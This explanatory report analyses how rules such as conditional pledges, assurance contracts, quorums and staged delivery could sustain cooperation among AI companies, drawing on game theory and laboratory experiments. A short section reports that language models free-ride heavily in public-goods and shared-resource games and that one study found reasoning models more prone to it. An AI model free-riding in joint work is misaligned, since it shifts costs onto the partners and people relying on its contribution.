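If every signatory promises to act if all the others do, nobody breaks a promise when nobody acts. Suppose all six companies promise to match the lowest effort among the others. The promises hold if everyone's effort is 10, but also if everyone's is 4 or 0. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, there are eleven such outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this problem by assuming that each company judges a set of promises by the outcome it likes best among those that satisfy them. They mention that the parties could instead agree in advance on a procedure for picking one, in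 which case the choice of procedure determines the outcome. A calculation that starts with everyone at 0 stays there. One that starts with everyone at 10 and lowers efforts until all the promises hold will stay at 10, or stop at 4 if one company has capped its effort there. In a written agreement, the nearest equivalent to starting at 10 is a clause under which everyone begins on a set date unless a signatory has given notice that it won't.

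Binding conditional promises also work against free-riding. In the two-party free-riding table at the start, if B has bound itself to do whatever A does, A can choose only between both delivering, worth 3, and both holding back, worth 2. With more parties, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. If five companies round up instead, the sixth can cut its effort from 10 to 9 while the others stay at 10, and its payoff rises from 14 to 14.6. If they round down, they also drop to 9 and its payoff falls to 12.6. If one company contributes nothing, five others that start at 10 and round down will drop to 8, then 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

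Signatories' conditions must be compatible. If A promises to open its model to evaluators exactly when B does, and B promises to do so exactly when A doesn't, no outcome fits both promises. Too much freedom in choosing conditions is also a problem. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that with four or more parties, for any outcome, even a bad one, there is a set of conditional promises that can hold it in place.

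All of this assumes that someone can tell whether the condition has been met. In the smart-contract scheme, each company deposits money, and the program can verify the deposits. It can't verify that a company has stopped a training run, so it has to rely on an outside assessor, who can make mistakes. If each partner that delivers has a 5% chance of being wrongly reported as failing, a company that promised to act only if all five partners do will find its condition unmet 23% of the time even when all five have delivered. With fifteen partners, this happens 54% of the time. The opposite mistake is to report that a company delivered when it didn't, which lets it free-ride. A conditional promise with no agreed test may be worse than an unconditional one, because it gives every signatory an excuse for not delivering.

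### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge, and otherwise lapses or is refunded. The condition is about what the others sign, so the parties can settle whether it has been met before anyone has done any work.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a 6-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works alone wastes effort worth 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others work gains 950. The mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up. This removes the risk of wasted effort, but a resident still gains 50 more by staying at home if enough others work. The mayor then announces that work will begin only if everybody turns up. Nobody can now free-ride, and full attendance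 becomes an equilibrium.

An empty town hall is also an equilibrium, because a resident who expects even one other to stay away has no reason to go. With six signatories, the all-or-nothing contract has 58 equilibria in which each party either pledges or doesn't, and the project fails in 57 of them. If pledging takes even a little effort, such as the walk to the town hall, only two remain, one where everyone pledges and one where nobody does. Tabarrok points out that negative beliefs are then especially powerful, as doubt was in the weakest-link game.

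Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who pledged if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a public good is worth $100 to each person and each person's share of the cost is $80. If anyone refuses, everyone who pledged gets a $5 bonus. A person who pledges therefore gains $20 if the contract succeeds and $5 if it fails, while a person who refuses gets nothing, because the project needs everybody. Pledging is better whatever the others do, so nobody has to predict what they will do. If everyone reasons like this, the contract succeeds and the sponsor never pays the bonus, which can be very small. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that such bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments.

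The result is much weaker when the sponsor doesn't know what the project is worth to each party. In Tabarrok's example with private values, each party's value is equally likely to be anything between zero and a known maximum. The sponsor's most profitable contract then requires pledges from about half the group, and it succeeds only half the time, even if the project costs nothing to carry out. With a large group, the bonus also has to be about as big as the contribution. His formula for the sponsor's profit implies that such a contract can be expected to raise, after bonuses, at most about 17% of the project's total value with six parties and 4% with a hundred. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, concludes for similar reasons that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions.

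With six large companies, the sponsor may know enough about their interests for this not to matter. But it still has to find the money, and one company that would rather see no agreement can make the contract fail by refusing, which leaves the sponsor owing five bonuses. Conduct is also harder to refund than money, since a sponsor can return $80 but can't give a company back three months of slower development or erase what a rival learned from a shared test. The contract therefore has to settle who is taking part before anyone acts, and by itself it gives nobody a reason to deliver afterwards.

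### A common minimum

Pledges normally let each signatory choose its own level. In the free-riding version of the agreement, each company's most profitable level is zero, because a unit costs it 1 and returns it 0.4. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, analyse a different procedure, in which each participant proposes a minimum for everybody and the lowest proposal binds all of them.

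Under this rule, when the company with the lowest proposal raises it, everyone's effort rises, so that company gets 2.4 for every 1 it spends. It should therefore raise its proposal to the level it wants for the whole group, which is 10 here. Proposing 10 carries no risk, because if another company proposes 3, it owes only 3. If all six propose 10, each earns 14.

The same protection helps in the weakest-link version. Companies no longer have to guess how much effort the least committed one will make, because they learn this from the procedure before they spend anything.

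Schmidt and Ockenfels also compare the common minimum with tailored agreements, in which the parties try to approve a list that gives each of them its own contribution. When at least three of the four parties in their game take part, almost any list is an equilibrium. Each party prefers a list on which it contributes less and the others more, and nothing in the game singles out one list. A common minimum is easier to agree on because it is a single number, but it ignores differences in cost. They suggest that in some settings a proportional rule might fit better, such as contributions that rise with a country's income. AI companies would need a quantity that means roughly the same thing for all of them. Hours of outside testing might work, but it is harder to think of a suitable quantity for a slowdown.

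The most reluctant participant sets the level for everyone. If one of the six companies proposes 2, each earns 2.8 instead of 14. The other five would do better to go ahead at 10 without it, earning 10 each. Schmidt and Ockenfels recommend a similar approach for climate policy, starting with a club of willing parties and drawing in the rest later. But the company outside the club would earn 20, more than it could get by cooperating.

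The temptation to stay out exists even when nobody is reluctant, because it grows as the procedure becomes more effective. In their four-party game, the common minimum gives the efficient result only if at least three parties take part. The six-company example has the same cut-off. When three companies each contribute a unit, each gets back 1.2, but when two do, each gets back only 0.8, so two participants would propose zero. If membership is open, only three companies join, because a fourth would earn 6 by joining and 12 by staying out.

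The theory also assumes that participants must honour the result. Without enforcement, it predicts that self-interested parties will contribute nothing under any of the procedures, although people did contribute in laboratory experiments.

### Minimum participation rules

A minimum participation rule keeps an agreement from taking effect until a set number or share of parties has joined. It works by making each party pivotal, so that the agreement takes effect only if that party joins. Tabarrok observes that the public-good problem then disappears, because a party that must pay to get the good treats it like any private purchase.

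The table shows the effect in the free-riding version, when members contribute 10 units each and companies outside the agreement contribute nothing.

| Rule | Companies that join | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| At least five | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| All six | 6 | 14 | none outside |

Without a rule, membership stops at three because if one of them left, the other two would give up. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves more generally that self-enforcing agreements can sustain full cooperation only among a "small" number of countries. That limit depends on the problem and can be below three or 200 or more. In the example, all six companies would join without a rule if each unit brought every company 0.18 instead of 0.4. The gains would then be so small that five companies could not make the agreement worthwhile, so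 none of the six would leave.

Countries that want to free-ride may accept a minimum participation rule, even though it is designed to stop them, because it gives them a larger coalition to benefit from. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model this choice in stages. Countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. Some but not all countries form a coalition, and the rule holds it together. In the table, a company that expects to be the outsider likewise prefers "at least five" to both alternatives. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* adds that even where full participation would be best overall, a country with enough bargaining power can obtain a rule that leaves room for it to stay out.

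Requiring everybody to sign closes that gap but gives each party a veto. Suppose the agreement is worth 14 to each of five companies and only 1 to the sixth. If the sixth refuses to sign, it loses 1 and the others lose 70 in total, so it can demand a large payment for its signature. A reluctant company might also refuse without wanting payment, simply because it prefers that the agreement never start.

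The veto also depends on whether the other companies would keep the rule after a refusal. Suppose five companies have signed and the sixth refuses. The five can keep the rule and earn nothing, or waive it and earn 10 each. If the sixth expects them to waive it, it holds out for 20. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett applies this test to enforcement in general, arguing that a threat is credible only if the countries would want to carry it out. He thinks side payments can usually settle who should do how much, but on their own do almost nothing to make an agreement enforceable. So if a rule requiring all six to sign is to work, the companies need some way to stop themselves from amending it, or a joint result that is worthless with five.

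The rule also covers only joining, not delivery. Each party is pivotal when it signs, but once the agreement is in force, a signatory that quietly does less no longer causes it to collapse, unless the text also makes continued delivery by the required number of parties a condition.

### Delivering in stages

Staged delivery splits an obligation into steps, so each party sees the others' last step before taking its next one. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who suggested in 1960 that giving in stages can build trust.

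For a pure coordination problem, taking turns may be enough. In the two-party coordination game, B does best to deliver once A has visibly done so. With six companies in a fixed order, the last delivers if the first five have, the fifth expects this and delivers too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. An agreed order also means nobody has to wait for a volunteer to go first. But delivering one after another takes as long as queuing for a single evaluator, and a single company that secretly loses more than it gains by delivering can stop the sequence after others have already delivered.

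Delivering in small steps helps against free-riding. In the free-riding version, a company that delivers all 10 units before anyone else risks losing 6. If all six companies instead deliver one unit a month and stop as soon as anyone falls short, a company can lose at most 0.6 by delivering when others don't. A company that skips a month saves 0.6 but forfeits 1.4 for every later month in which the others would have continued.

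This works until the last month, when each company has nothing left to forfeit and does better to keep its final unit. But if everyone knows that the last step won't happen, the month before becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it. Applied strictly, this reasoning extends back to the first month, so no company delivers anything.

One remedy is a benefit that arrives only on completion, such as an incident database that nobody can search until every company's records are in. If companies deliver everything at once, this benefit must be worth more than 6 to each of them to outweigh the gain from withholding. If they deliver in ten steps, it must be worth only more than 0.6, because by the last step each company has just one unit left to withhold.

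Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, work out the general theory. In their model, parties can contribute any amount in any period and observe only the total. If there are enough periods, and the parties are patient and have similar preferences, some equilibria essentially complete the project. In some of these, the time to completion shrinks towards zero as the periods get shorter, so stages need not cause long delays. Duffy and colleagues summarise the result as showing that several rounds can achieve what a single round can't, but only if completion brings a distinct jump in benefits.

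Encouragingly, the parties need to see only the total. If it falls short, everyone stops, and nobody has to prove who caused the shortfall. Some equilibria complete the project, but the parties may not reach one. In the six-company example, contributing nothing is still an equilibrium if nobody expects the others to start.

Another remedy for the last-step problem is to leave the end date open. If a joint slowdown comes up for renewal every month, a company that breaks it always risks losing future cooperation. This works only if the companies care enough about later months, and it gives up the clear finish that makes a promise easy to check.

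More steps also mean more checks. Six companies taking ten steps each require sixty checks. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45%. A rule that stops everything at the first reported failure would stop nearly half of the agreements that everyone was keeping. A short period in which a company can contest or repair a reported failure would prevent most of these mistaken stops, but it would also give a real free-rider a little more time.

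Some obligations are hard to divide into stages. A company can slow down one month at a time, and can open its model to a few tests before it allows the rest, but it can't usefully hand over a tenth of a trade secret. Steps that a company can reverse also give weaker assurance. In Marx and Matthews's model, contributions accumulate, whereas a company that has slowed down for five months can speed up again in the sixth.

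### Fallback rules

The rules so far are meant to make every signatory deliver. A fallback rule sets in advance what happens if one doesn't. The most common is probably a quorum, under which the agreement goes ahead if enough signatories have delivered.

If six companies are each 90% reliable, all six deliver 53% of the time. Any one of the six could be the one that fails, so the probability of exactly one failure is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 35%. A rule that requires at least five of the six to deliver therefore succeeds 89% of the time.

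| Missing signatories allowed | Six signatories | Sixteen signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 19% |
| 1 | 89% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% |

Allowing one of six companies to fail brings success closer to certainty than allowing two of sixteen to fail. If there is also a 5% chance of a shock that stops every company, as in the earlier calculation, requiring only five of the six to deliver raises the chance of success from 69% to 92%, and no quorum can raise it above 95%.

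These figures take the companies' reliability as fixed, but the quorum may change it. Suppose the joint result is worth 2 to each company and delivering costs 1. A company believes that each of its five partners has a 90% chance of delivering. If the agreement needs all six, the company's own delivery decides the outcome whenever the other five deliver, which has a 59% chance of happening. Delivering is then worth 1.18 on average, more than it costs. If five are enough, the company's delivery decides the outcome only when exactly four of the others deliver, which has a 33% chance of happening. Delivering is then worth only 0.66 on average, so the company does better to hold back.

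Tabarrok also finds that when his contracts need fewer pledges than there are people, exactly the required number pledge and the rest free-ride. With six companies and a quorum of five, there are six such outcomes, one for each company that might free-ride. Every company would like to be the free-rider, which can start another war of attrition. If one company deliberately free-rides, the other five must all deliver. With a 0.9 chance of each delivering, they succeed 59% of the time. The quorum then raises the chance of success from 53% to 59%, instead of to the 89% expected if all six tried to deliver.

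The severity of this problem depends on the cost of delivering. When all the companies are equally reliable, the chance that one company's delivery decides whether a five-of-six agreement succeeds never exceeds 41%. If delivering costs more than 41% of what the result is worth to a company, there is no equilibrium in which all six make the same nonzero effort. If delivering costs 25%, there is an equilibrium in which each company delivers 93% of the time and the agreement succeeds 95% of the time. A quorum therefore suits inexpensive obligations, such as filing incident reports, better than expensive ones. It also helps only where five contributions produce most of the benefit of six, which may not be the case for a slowdown if the sixth company races ahead.

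Signatories can also reserve the spare place for accidents by having an auditor confirm that the missing company tried. Or they can deny the benefits to any company that fails to deliver. Tabarrok shows that if only those who pledged can use the good, pledging is the better choice whatever number the contract requires. Companies could restrict access to a shared test suite or incident database this way, but they can't exclude a rival from the benefits of safer AI development. A company that loses access to the incident database will also presumably stop reporting to it, which hurts the group. Barrett argues that trade sanctions against countries outside a treaty make a country want to join if a significant number of others have. Participation then becomes a coordination game, so the early joiners still need a reason to believe that others will follow.

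A substitute provider does the missing party's share. If a substitute has a 70% chance of repairing any failure, each company's effective reliability rises from 90% to 97%, and the chance that all six parts are in place rises from 53% to 83%. If there is only one substitute and it can handle only one failure, that chance is 78%. A second evaluator could relieve a bottleneck at the first, but nobody else can provide a company's own model or slow down on its behalf. The defaulting company should have to pay for the substitute, or it may decide from the beginning to leave the work to the substitute.

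An automatic default is a consequence that applies until a company reports. For example, the signatories might agree to treat a model as high-risk until its test results arrive, so that a company that delays is worse off. In the war of attrition, a default that doubled the monthly loss from delay would halve the average wait for six companies from 5 months to 2.5. The group also wouldn't have to vote on whether to blame someone. The consequence is hard to choose. Companies can accept a mild one instead of delivering, while a harsh one may keep them from signing or punish a company whose evaluator was late.

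An expiry clause releases everyone if the agreement hasn't taken effect by a certain date. It protects a company from staying bound to a promise the others have abandoned, and it makes failure visible on a known day. But the date has to allow for the slowest honest party. If six companies each need a month on average, with the random finishing times used earlier, a two-month limit would end 58% of agreements in which everyone was working in good faith, and a six-month limit would end 1.5%. Letting the agreement take effect once five of the six have finished would cut the failures under the two-month limit to 19%. A company that never wanted the agreement will be content to wait for either date, so expiry works best with a default that leaves companies worse off for waiting.

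| Failure | Rules that address it | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories doubt that the others will deliver | Conditional commitments; assurance contracts; a common minimum | Everyone may stay at zero unless the rule starts from full delivery or pays a bonus for pledging; under a common minimum, the most reluctant party sets the level |
| A signatory would rather free-ride | Binding conditional commitments; minimum participation rules; small steps with a gain on completion; exclusion | Vetoes, withholding at the last step, and the cost of losing whoever is excluded |
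| Nobody wants to go first | A common start date; an agreed order; assurance contracts | One unwilling party can stop the sequence or the contract |
| Joint work drags on | Staged delivery; automatic defaults; expiry | More checks to get wrong, and deadlines that catch honest latecomers |
| One missing part holds up the result | Quorums; substitute providers | Companies compete for the spare place or leave their work to the substitute |
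| Outsiders can't tell who failed | Individual checks at each stage; automatic defaults | False alarms, and penalties for failures that someone else caused |
| A laggard profits from the others' restraint | Binding conditional commitments; participation rules that also cover delivery | One party's refusal can end everyone's restraint |

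## Laboratory experiments on how groups fail

A weakest-link game has an equilibrium at every effort level, so researchers have to observe real groups to learn which one they reach. Experimenters can put similar people into the same game and change one thing, such as the size of the group or the cost of effort, so they can attribute any change in behaviour to it. But the players are mostly students with a few dollars or euros at stake, while AI companies take legal advice, answer to investors and know their rivals by name. The direction of a laboratory effect is therefore more likely to carry over to companies than its size, and a laboratory success rate is a poor estimate of how often companies will deliver.

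### The fall to the lowest effort

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiment on bottlenecks, with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort *eᵢ* from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

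0.20 · min(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*) − 0.10 · *eᵢ* + 0.60.

If every student chose an effort of 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The students couldn't talk to each other, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort in the group. A typical two-hour session could pay from $5.74 to $35.30.

First-round choices varied widely. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1, the most common choice in every group. A group whose members all chose 1 earned 60 cents less per student per round than it could have, although no student could gain from the others' losses.

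In large groups, the minimum quickly falls to 1, the lowest choice, because these groups are more likely to include at least one cautious person. Once the experimenter announces a minimum of 1, anyone who expects it to be 1 again does best by choosing 1 too.

The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. Immediately, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost came back, the group collapsed faster than the first time despite its recent success, with 84% choosing 1 within five rounds. Crawford takes the middle phase as evidence that the students had understood the game all along and that doubt about the others had kept their choices low. A record of full delivery from a time when delivery took little effort may be a poor guide to what signatories will do when it takes a lot.

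Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. These students had just sunk to the lowest effort in a large group, so their characters can't explain that failure. A student with a fixed partner could keep choosing 7 in the hope that the partner would follow, and Crawford thinks this is the only part of the experiment where students tried to influence later choices. Frontier developers also face the same few rivals year after year, which is a reason for some optimism, but there are more than two of them.

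In a few large-group sessions, the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead of only the lowest, but this extra information seemed to make little difference. Even if fourteen people tried hard, a low effort by the fifteenth would still determine the result.

Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) count only seven independent observations in the large-group evidence, fewer than the number of students, because members of a group react to each other and each group therefore counts once. All seven groups fell, which would happen less than 1% of the time if groups were as likely to rise as to fall. Crawford also notes that other experimenters obtained similar results.

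In a separate series, van Huyck and colleagues tied earnings to the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Groups of nine settled at their first-round median. One person's low effort can't lower a median much, so effort didn't decline over time, but it didn't rise in groups that started low either. The two games aren't perfectly comparable, because students in the median game also paid a growing penalty for straying from the median.

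### How much the cost of effort matters

Under the 1/*n* rule from the game-theory section, groups should drift towards high effort when the cost ratio multiplied by the number of players is below 1, and towards low effort when it is above 1. Goeree and Holt point out that the large groups at Texas A&M were extreme cases, with a product of either zero or about seven, so nearly any theory in which costs and group size matter would have predicted the result. For the pairs, the product was exactly 1, where the rule makes no prediction.

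Goeree and Holt therefore tested cases nearer the line. In their main experiment, University of Virginia students, in six sessions of ten, played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. Each student chose an effort between 110 and 170 and received, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus the cost of their own. Each unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent in three sessions and three-quarters of a cent in the other three.

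All six sessions began near the middle of the range, whatever the cost, but by the fifth round the low-cost and high-cost sessions had separated. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost ones, a gap of more than half the available range. All three low-cost sessions finished above all three high-cost ones, which would happen by chance one time in twenty. Since the first choices were alike, the cost must have affected effort through what the students learned from round to round. A group's initial effort is therefore a weak guide to its final effort.

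The table sets the two experiments against the rule.

| Experiment | Players | Cost ratio | Cost ratio × players | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Huyck and colleagues | 14–16 | 0 | 0 | 96% at the highest effort |
| Goeree and Holt | 3, changing | 0.1 | 0.3 | Rose and stuck at the top |
| Goeree and Holt | 2, changing | 0.25 | 0.5 | Rose to 159 |
| van Huyck and colleagues | 2, fixed | 0.5 | 1 | 90% at the highest effort |
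| van Huyck and colleagues | 2, changing | 0.5 | 1 | No clear trend |
| Goeree and Holt | 2, changing | 0.75 | 1.5 | Fell to 126 |
| Goeree and Holt | 3, changing | 0.5 | 1.5 | Fell |
| van Huyck and colleagues | 14–16 | 0.5 | 7–8 | 72% at the lowest effort |

The rule gets the direction right in every row where it makes a prediction, but it overstates the distance. Taken literally, it puts the pairs at 170 and 110, and they stopped well short of both. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, choices did not move towards the extremes after the sixth or seventh round, so more time would probably not have closed the gap. The version of the theory that allows for errors came closer, with predictions of 154 and 126, although Goeree and Holt had fitted its error term to these same sessions. They then used the fitted term to predict the games with three players, where it gave roughly the right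 levels, but those games had only one session at each cost.

Groups in the same conditions could also get very different results. One high-cost session finished at 112, almost the minimum, while the other two finished at 131 and 135. Students in the lowest session had made more extreme choices in the first three rounds, and Goeree and Holt suspect that this left them more pessimistic. A theory that predicts average behavior can't identify which industry will start badly.

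Group size matters most when groups are small. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Knez and Camerer (1994) in which coordination steadily worsened as groups grew, with the biggest drop between two players and three. With a cost ratio of one half, a group of two is on the dividing line and a group of three is on the wrong side of it. Knez and Camerer's explanation is that two players need to think only about each other, while in a group of three each must also guess what the other two believe about one another.

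### Missing a collective target

In a threshold game, one person can make up for another's low contribution, but groups still often fail. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which each member of a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

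A player who contributes an equal share of the target, €20, keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying an equal share to reach the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90% risk.

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
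| 10% | 0 of 10 |

The groups in the bottom row followed their financial incentives. The five failures in the top row are harder to explain, because every member stood to lose from them. Those groups narrowly missed the target, which is the most expensive way to fail because their members had contributed nearly the full amount and still faced a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

Each version had only ten groups, so chance could explain some of the differences. If risk had no effect, a gap at least as wide as that between five successes and none would appear about 3% of the time, and one at least as wide as that between five and one would appear about 14% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that groups try harder when failure is more dangerous, but it provides little evidence about where between 10% and 90% the change happens.

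Real signatories rarely start as equals, and a later experiment with 240 students tested the effect of unequal starting positions. It used the same target, groups of six and 50% risk of loss, but fixed what players paid in the first three rounds. In some groups, every member had to pay €2 per round. In others, half the members had to pay €4 per round and the rest paid nothing. All groups had then collected €36, but the unequal groups had three members with €28 left and three with €40. When players couldn't communicate, five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. Successful groups tended to be those whose richer members closed the gap by paying more in later rounds.

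On success rates alone, five successes against two is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference that large about a third of the time. Half of the equal groups succeeded at 50% risk, but only one of Milinski and colleagues' ten groups did, so neither rate can be assumed to hold generally. The gap may have arisen because the compulsory first rounds reassured players by putting every group on schedule, or because the students in the two experiments differed.

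Other experiments have examined how group members divide the contributions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and compared it with groups whose six members started with between €20 and €60. Each group still had €240 in total, so any difference had to come from the distribution. Players who started with less gave a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. A group can therefore reach its target and still leave some members with a grievance, which would matter if they had to contribute together again. Among AI companies, the closest equivalent to a poorer player may be a small developer that spends a larger share of its staff time on a shared test.

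### When nobody knows how much is enough

Everyone in these games knew the target, but in climate policy, as in AI safety, the parties may know that a dangerous threshold exists without knowing where it lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of ten that could propose a target and announce pledges before contributing. When players knew the threshold, the danger of crossing it turned the negotiation into a coordination game, and groups were almost certain to act together to avoid it. Uncertainty about the severity of the damage made little difference, but when players didn't know where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

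Milinski and colleagues' figures can illustrate why uncertainty about the target encourages free-riding. Suppose all six players have €20 left and will certainly lose it if the group misses the target. If the target is €120 and the fund stands at €119, a player who pays one more euro keeps the other €19. If the target is instead equally likely to be anywhere between €90 and €150, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of failure by only one-sixtieth. That is worth €2 to the group but 33 cents to the player who pays it, so each player does better to keep the euro.

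A narrower range restores the incentive to contribute. If the target lies between €112 and €128, an extra euro lowers the chance of failure by one-sixteenth and is worth €1.25 to the player who pays it. With these sums, an extra euro is worth more than it costs only when the range is narrower than about €20. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) reports a second experiment, which varied the width of the range and found a similar dividing line. Players free-rode when the range was wide and often avoided the catastrophe when it was narrow. Better science would therefore have to narrow the range past that line before it changed behaviour much.

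This finding is a problem for a joint slowdown of AI development, because nobody knows how much restraint would make the next generation of systems safe, and estimates differ enormously. Signatories can agree on a number, such as a six-month pause, but a company that doubts that the fifth or sixth month matters has little reason of its own to deliver it. A reporting system is closer to the version of the experiment with a known threshold, if analysts can say roughly how many companies' records they need.

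### Where punishment lands

The game theory of blame showed that outsiders who see only a joint failure can't tell who caused it. Experiments have also tested how people assign blame when they can see who did what. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four divide 20 points. The first player could choose an equal split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first and second players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each, or let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the two players who had no say in the split could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

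Most of the punishment fell on whichever player chose the unfair split, even when the first player had delegated the choice to the second. Yet by delegating, the first player gave up the chance to guarantee a fair split, knowing that the second player would gain from an unfair one. First players delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that they did so partly to avoid it. Bartling and Fischbacher could predict much of the punishment from how far each player's choice had raised the chance of the unfair outcome.

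The experiment bears only indirectly on blame among equal signatories, because one developer can't order another to do its part, and the punishers knew who had made the final choice. It more closely resembles a developer hiring an outside evaluator, or leaving a release decision to a board, and then blaming them when something goes wrong. On this evidence, the public might well accept that, even if the developer had chosen an evaluator with an obvious interest in approving.

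When every signatory must deliver, those that fail may also have an excuse that the experiment did not include. If two of six companies fail to hand over their models, each can truthfully say that the common test would have collapsed even if it had delivered. Both would still be responsible under Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, because each made success less likely when it chose not to deliver. It is an open question whether angry customers or officials would reason the same way.

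### Language models in the same games

Researchers have begun to run these games with language models as players. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. One of their six games is a weakest-link game for ten players, with the same effort scale and payoffs as the earlier example of six companies. The players are split into two groups of five, but the minimum is the lowest effort among all ten. Each model played 50 simulations of five rounds.

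The models did much better than the students at Texas A&M. Their play in the weakest-link game was close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time. The figure was only 2.4% in a public-goods game and 0.5% in a shared-resource game, where players gain by giving less or taking more than the others, so the models seem to free-ride a great deal even though they coordinate fairly well.

The 64% is hard to trust because the simulations ran model by model, so the ten players were apparently copies of one another. Copies given the same instructions tend to make the same choice, which removes most of the doubt about other players that causes human groups to fail. Ten agents from ten rival companies would be a harder test. The models' training data may also include the game and its textbook answer, which is that everyone should choose the maximum.

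Larger models played closer to the joint optimum, and so did models prompted to consider what the other players were thinking. Asking a model to reason step by step had no effect, and neither did group size, though Kumar and colleagues tested only a narrow range of sizes. They also found no sign that models trained to reason at length cooperate less, whereas a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues found that such models were more likely to free-ride. This disagreement is a reason not to treat either result as a fixed trait of reasoning models.

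Kumar and colleagues then had the same models work in teams on four scientific tasks, such as finding faulty sensor readings or mapping a resource. Four teams of two or three specialised agents worked in turn on a shared budget, so poor work or overspending by an early team could hurt the later ones. The tasks used artificial data with known answers, so the researchers could score the final reports for accuracy. Models that had put in more effort in the coordination games produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability.

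That makes the games an efficient screening test, typically cutting running time by a factor of 67 and text processed by a factor of 38. The evidence is still a correlation across models. To learn whether willingness to match the group's effort improves joint work, researchers would have to change only that trait in a model and see whether its reports got better.

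## Laboratory experiments and simulations that test remedies

Most experiments on remedies use the weakest-link game because large groups almost always fall to the lowest effort in it without help. Even a few groups that keep effort high with help are therefore informative.

### Starting small

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* tests whether a large group can keep its effort up if it starts as a pair. In the fifth round of the earlier experiments that Weber compares, every member chose the maximum effort in 86% of pairs, 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six or more.

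Weber's students chose among the seven effort levels used at Texas A&M, at the same cost ratio of one half. In nine sessions, two students played alone for the first five or six rounds while the other ten watched. The ten then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone had received at the start. They had seen the lowest effort chosen in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds. In five control sessions, all twelve students played from the beginning. The table shows the fourth round in which all twelve played.

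| How the group formed | Lowest effort in each session | Students choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grown, newcomers saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grown, newcomers saw nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the history kept a minimum of 7 as they grew from two members to twelve. No group of twelve had kept that minimum in earlier experiments. The 1/*n* rule, which does not include a group's history, clearly predicts the lowest effort for twelve players and a cost ratio of one half. Under those conditions, a player needs to be 94% sure that each of the eleven others will choose 7 before choosing it too. An unbroken record of sevens can apparently create that much confidence.

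Seventeen sessions is a small sample. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, a difference as large as the one between the grown groups and the controls would arise by chance about one time in ten. Growth with a visible history also failed outright in three sessions, where the minimum was already 1 when the twelfth student joined. The minimum fell 34 times across all the growth sessions, and 24 of those falls came in the first round after the group grew. One group came to expect the minimum to drop by one with each newcomer, and several members lowered their effort in advance.

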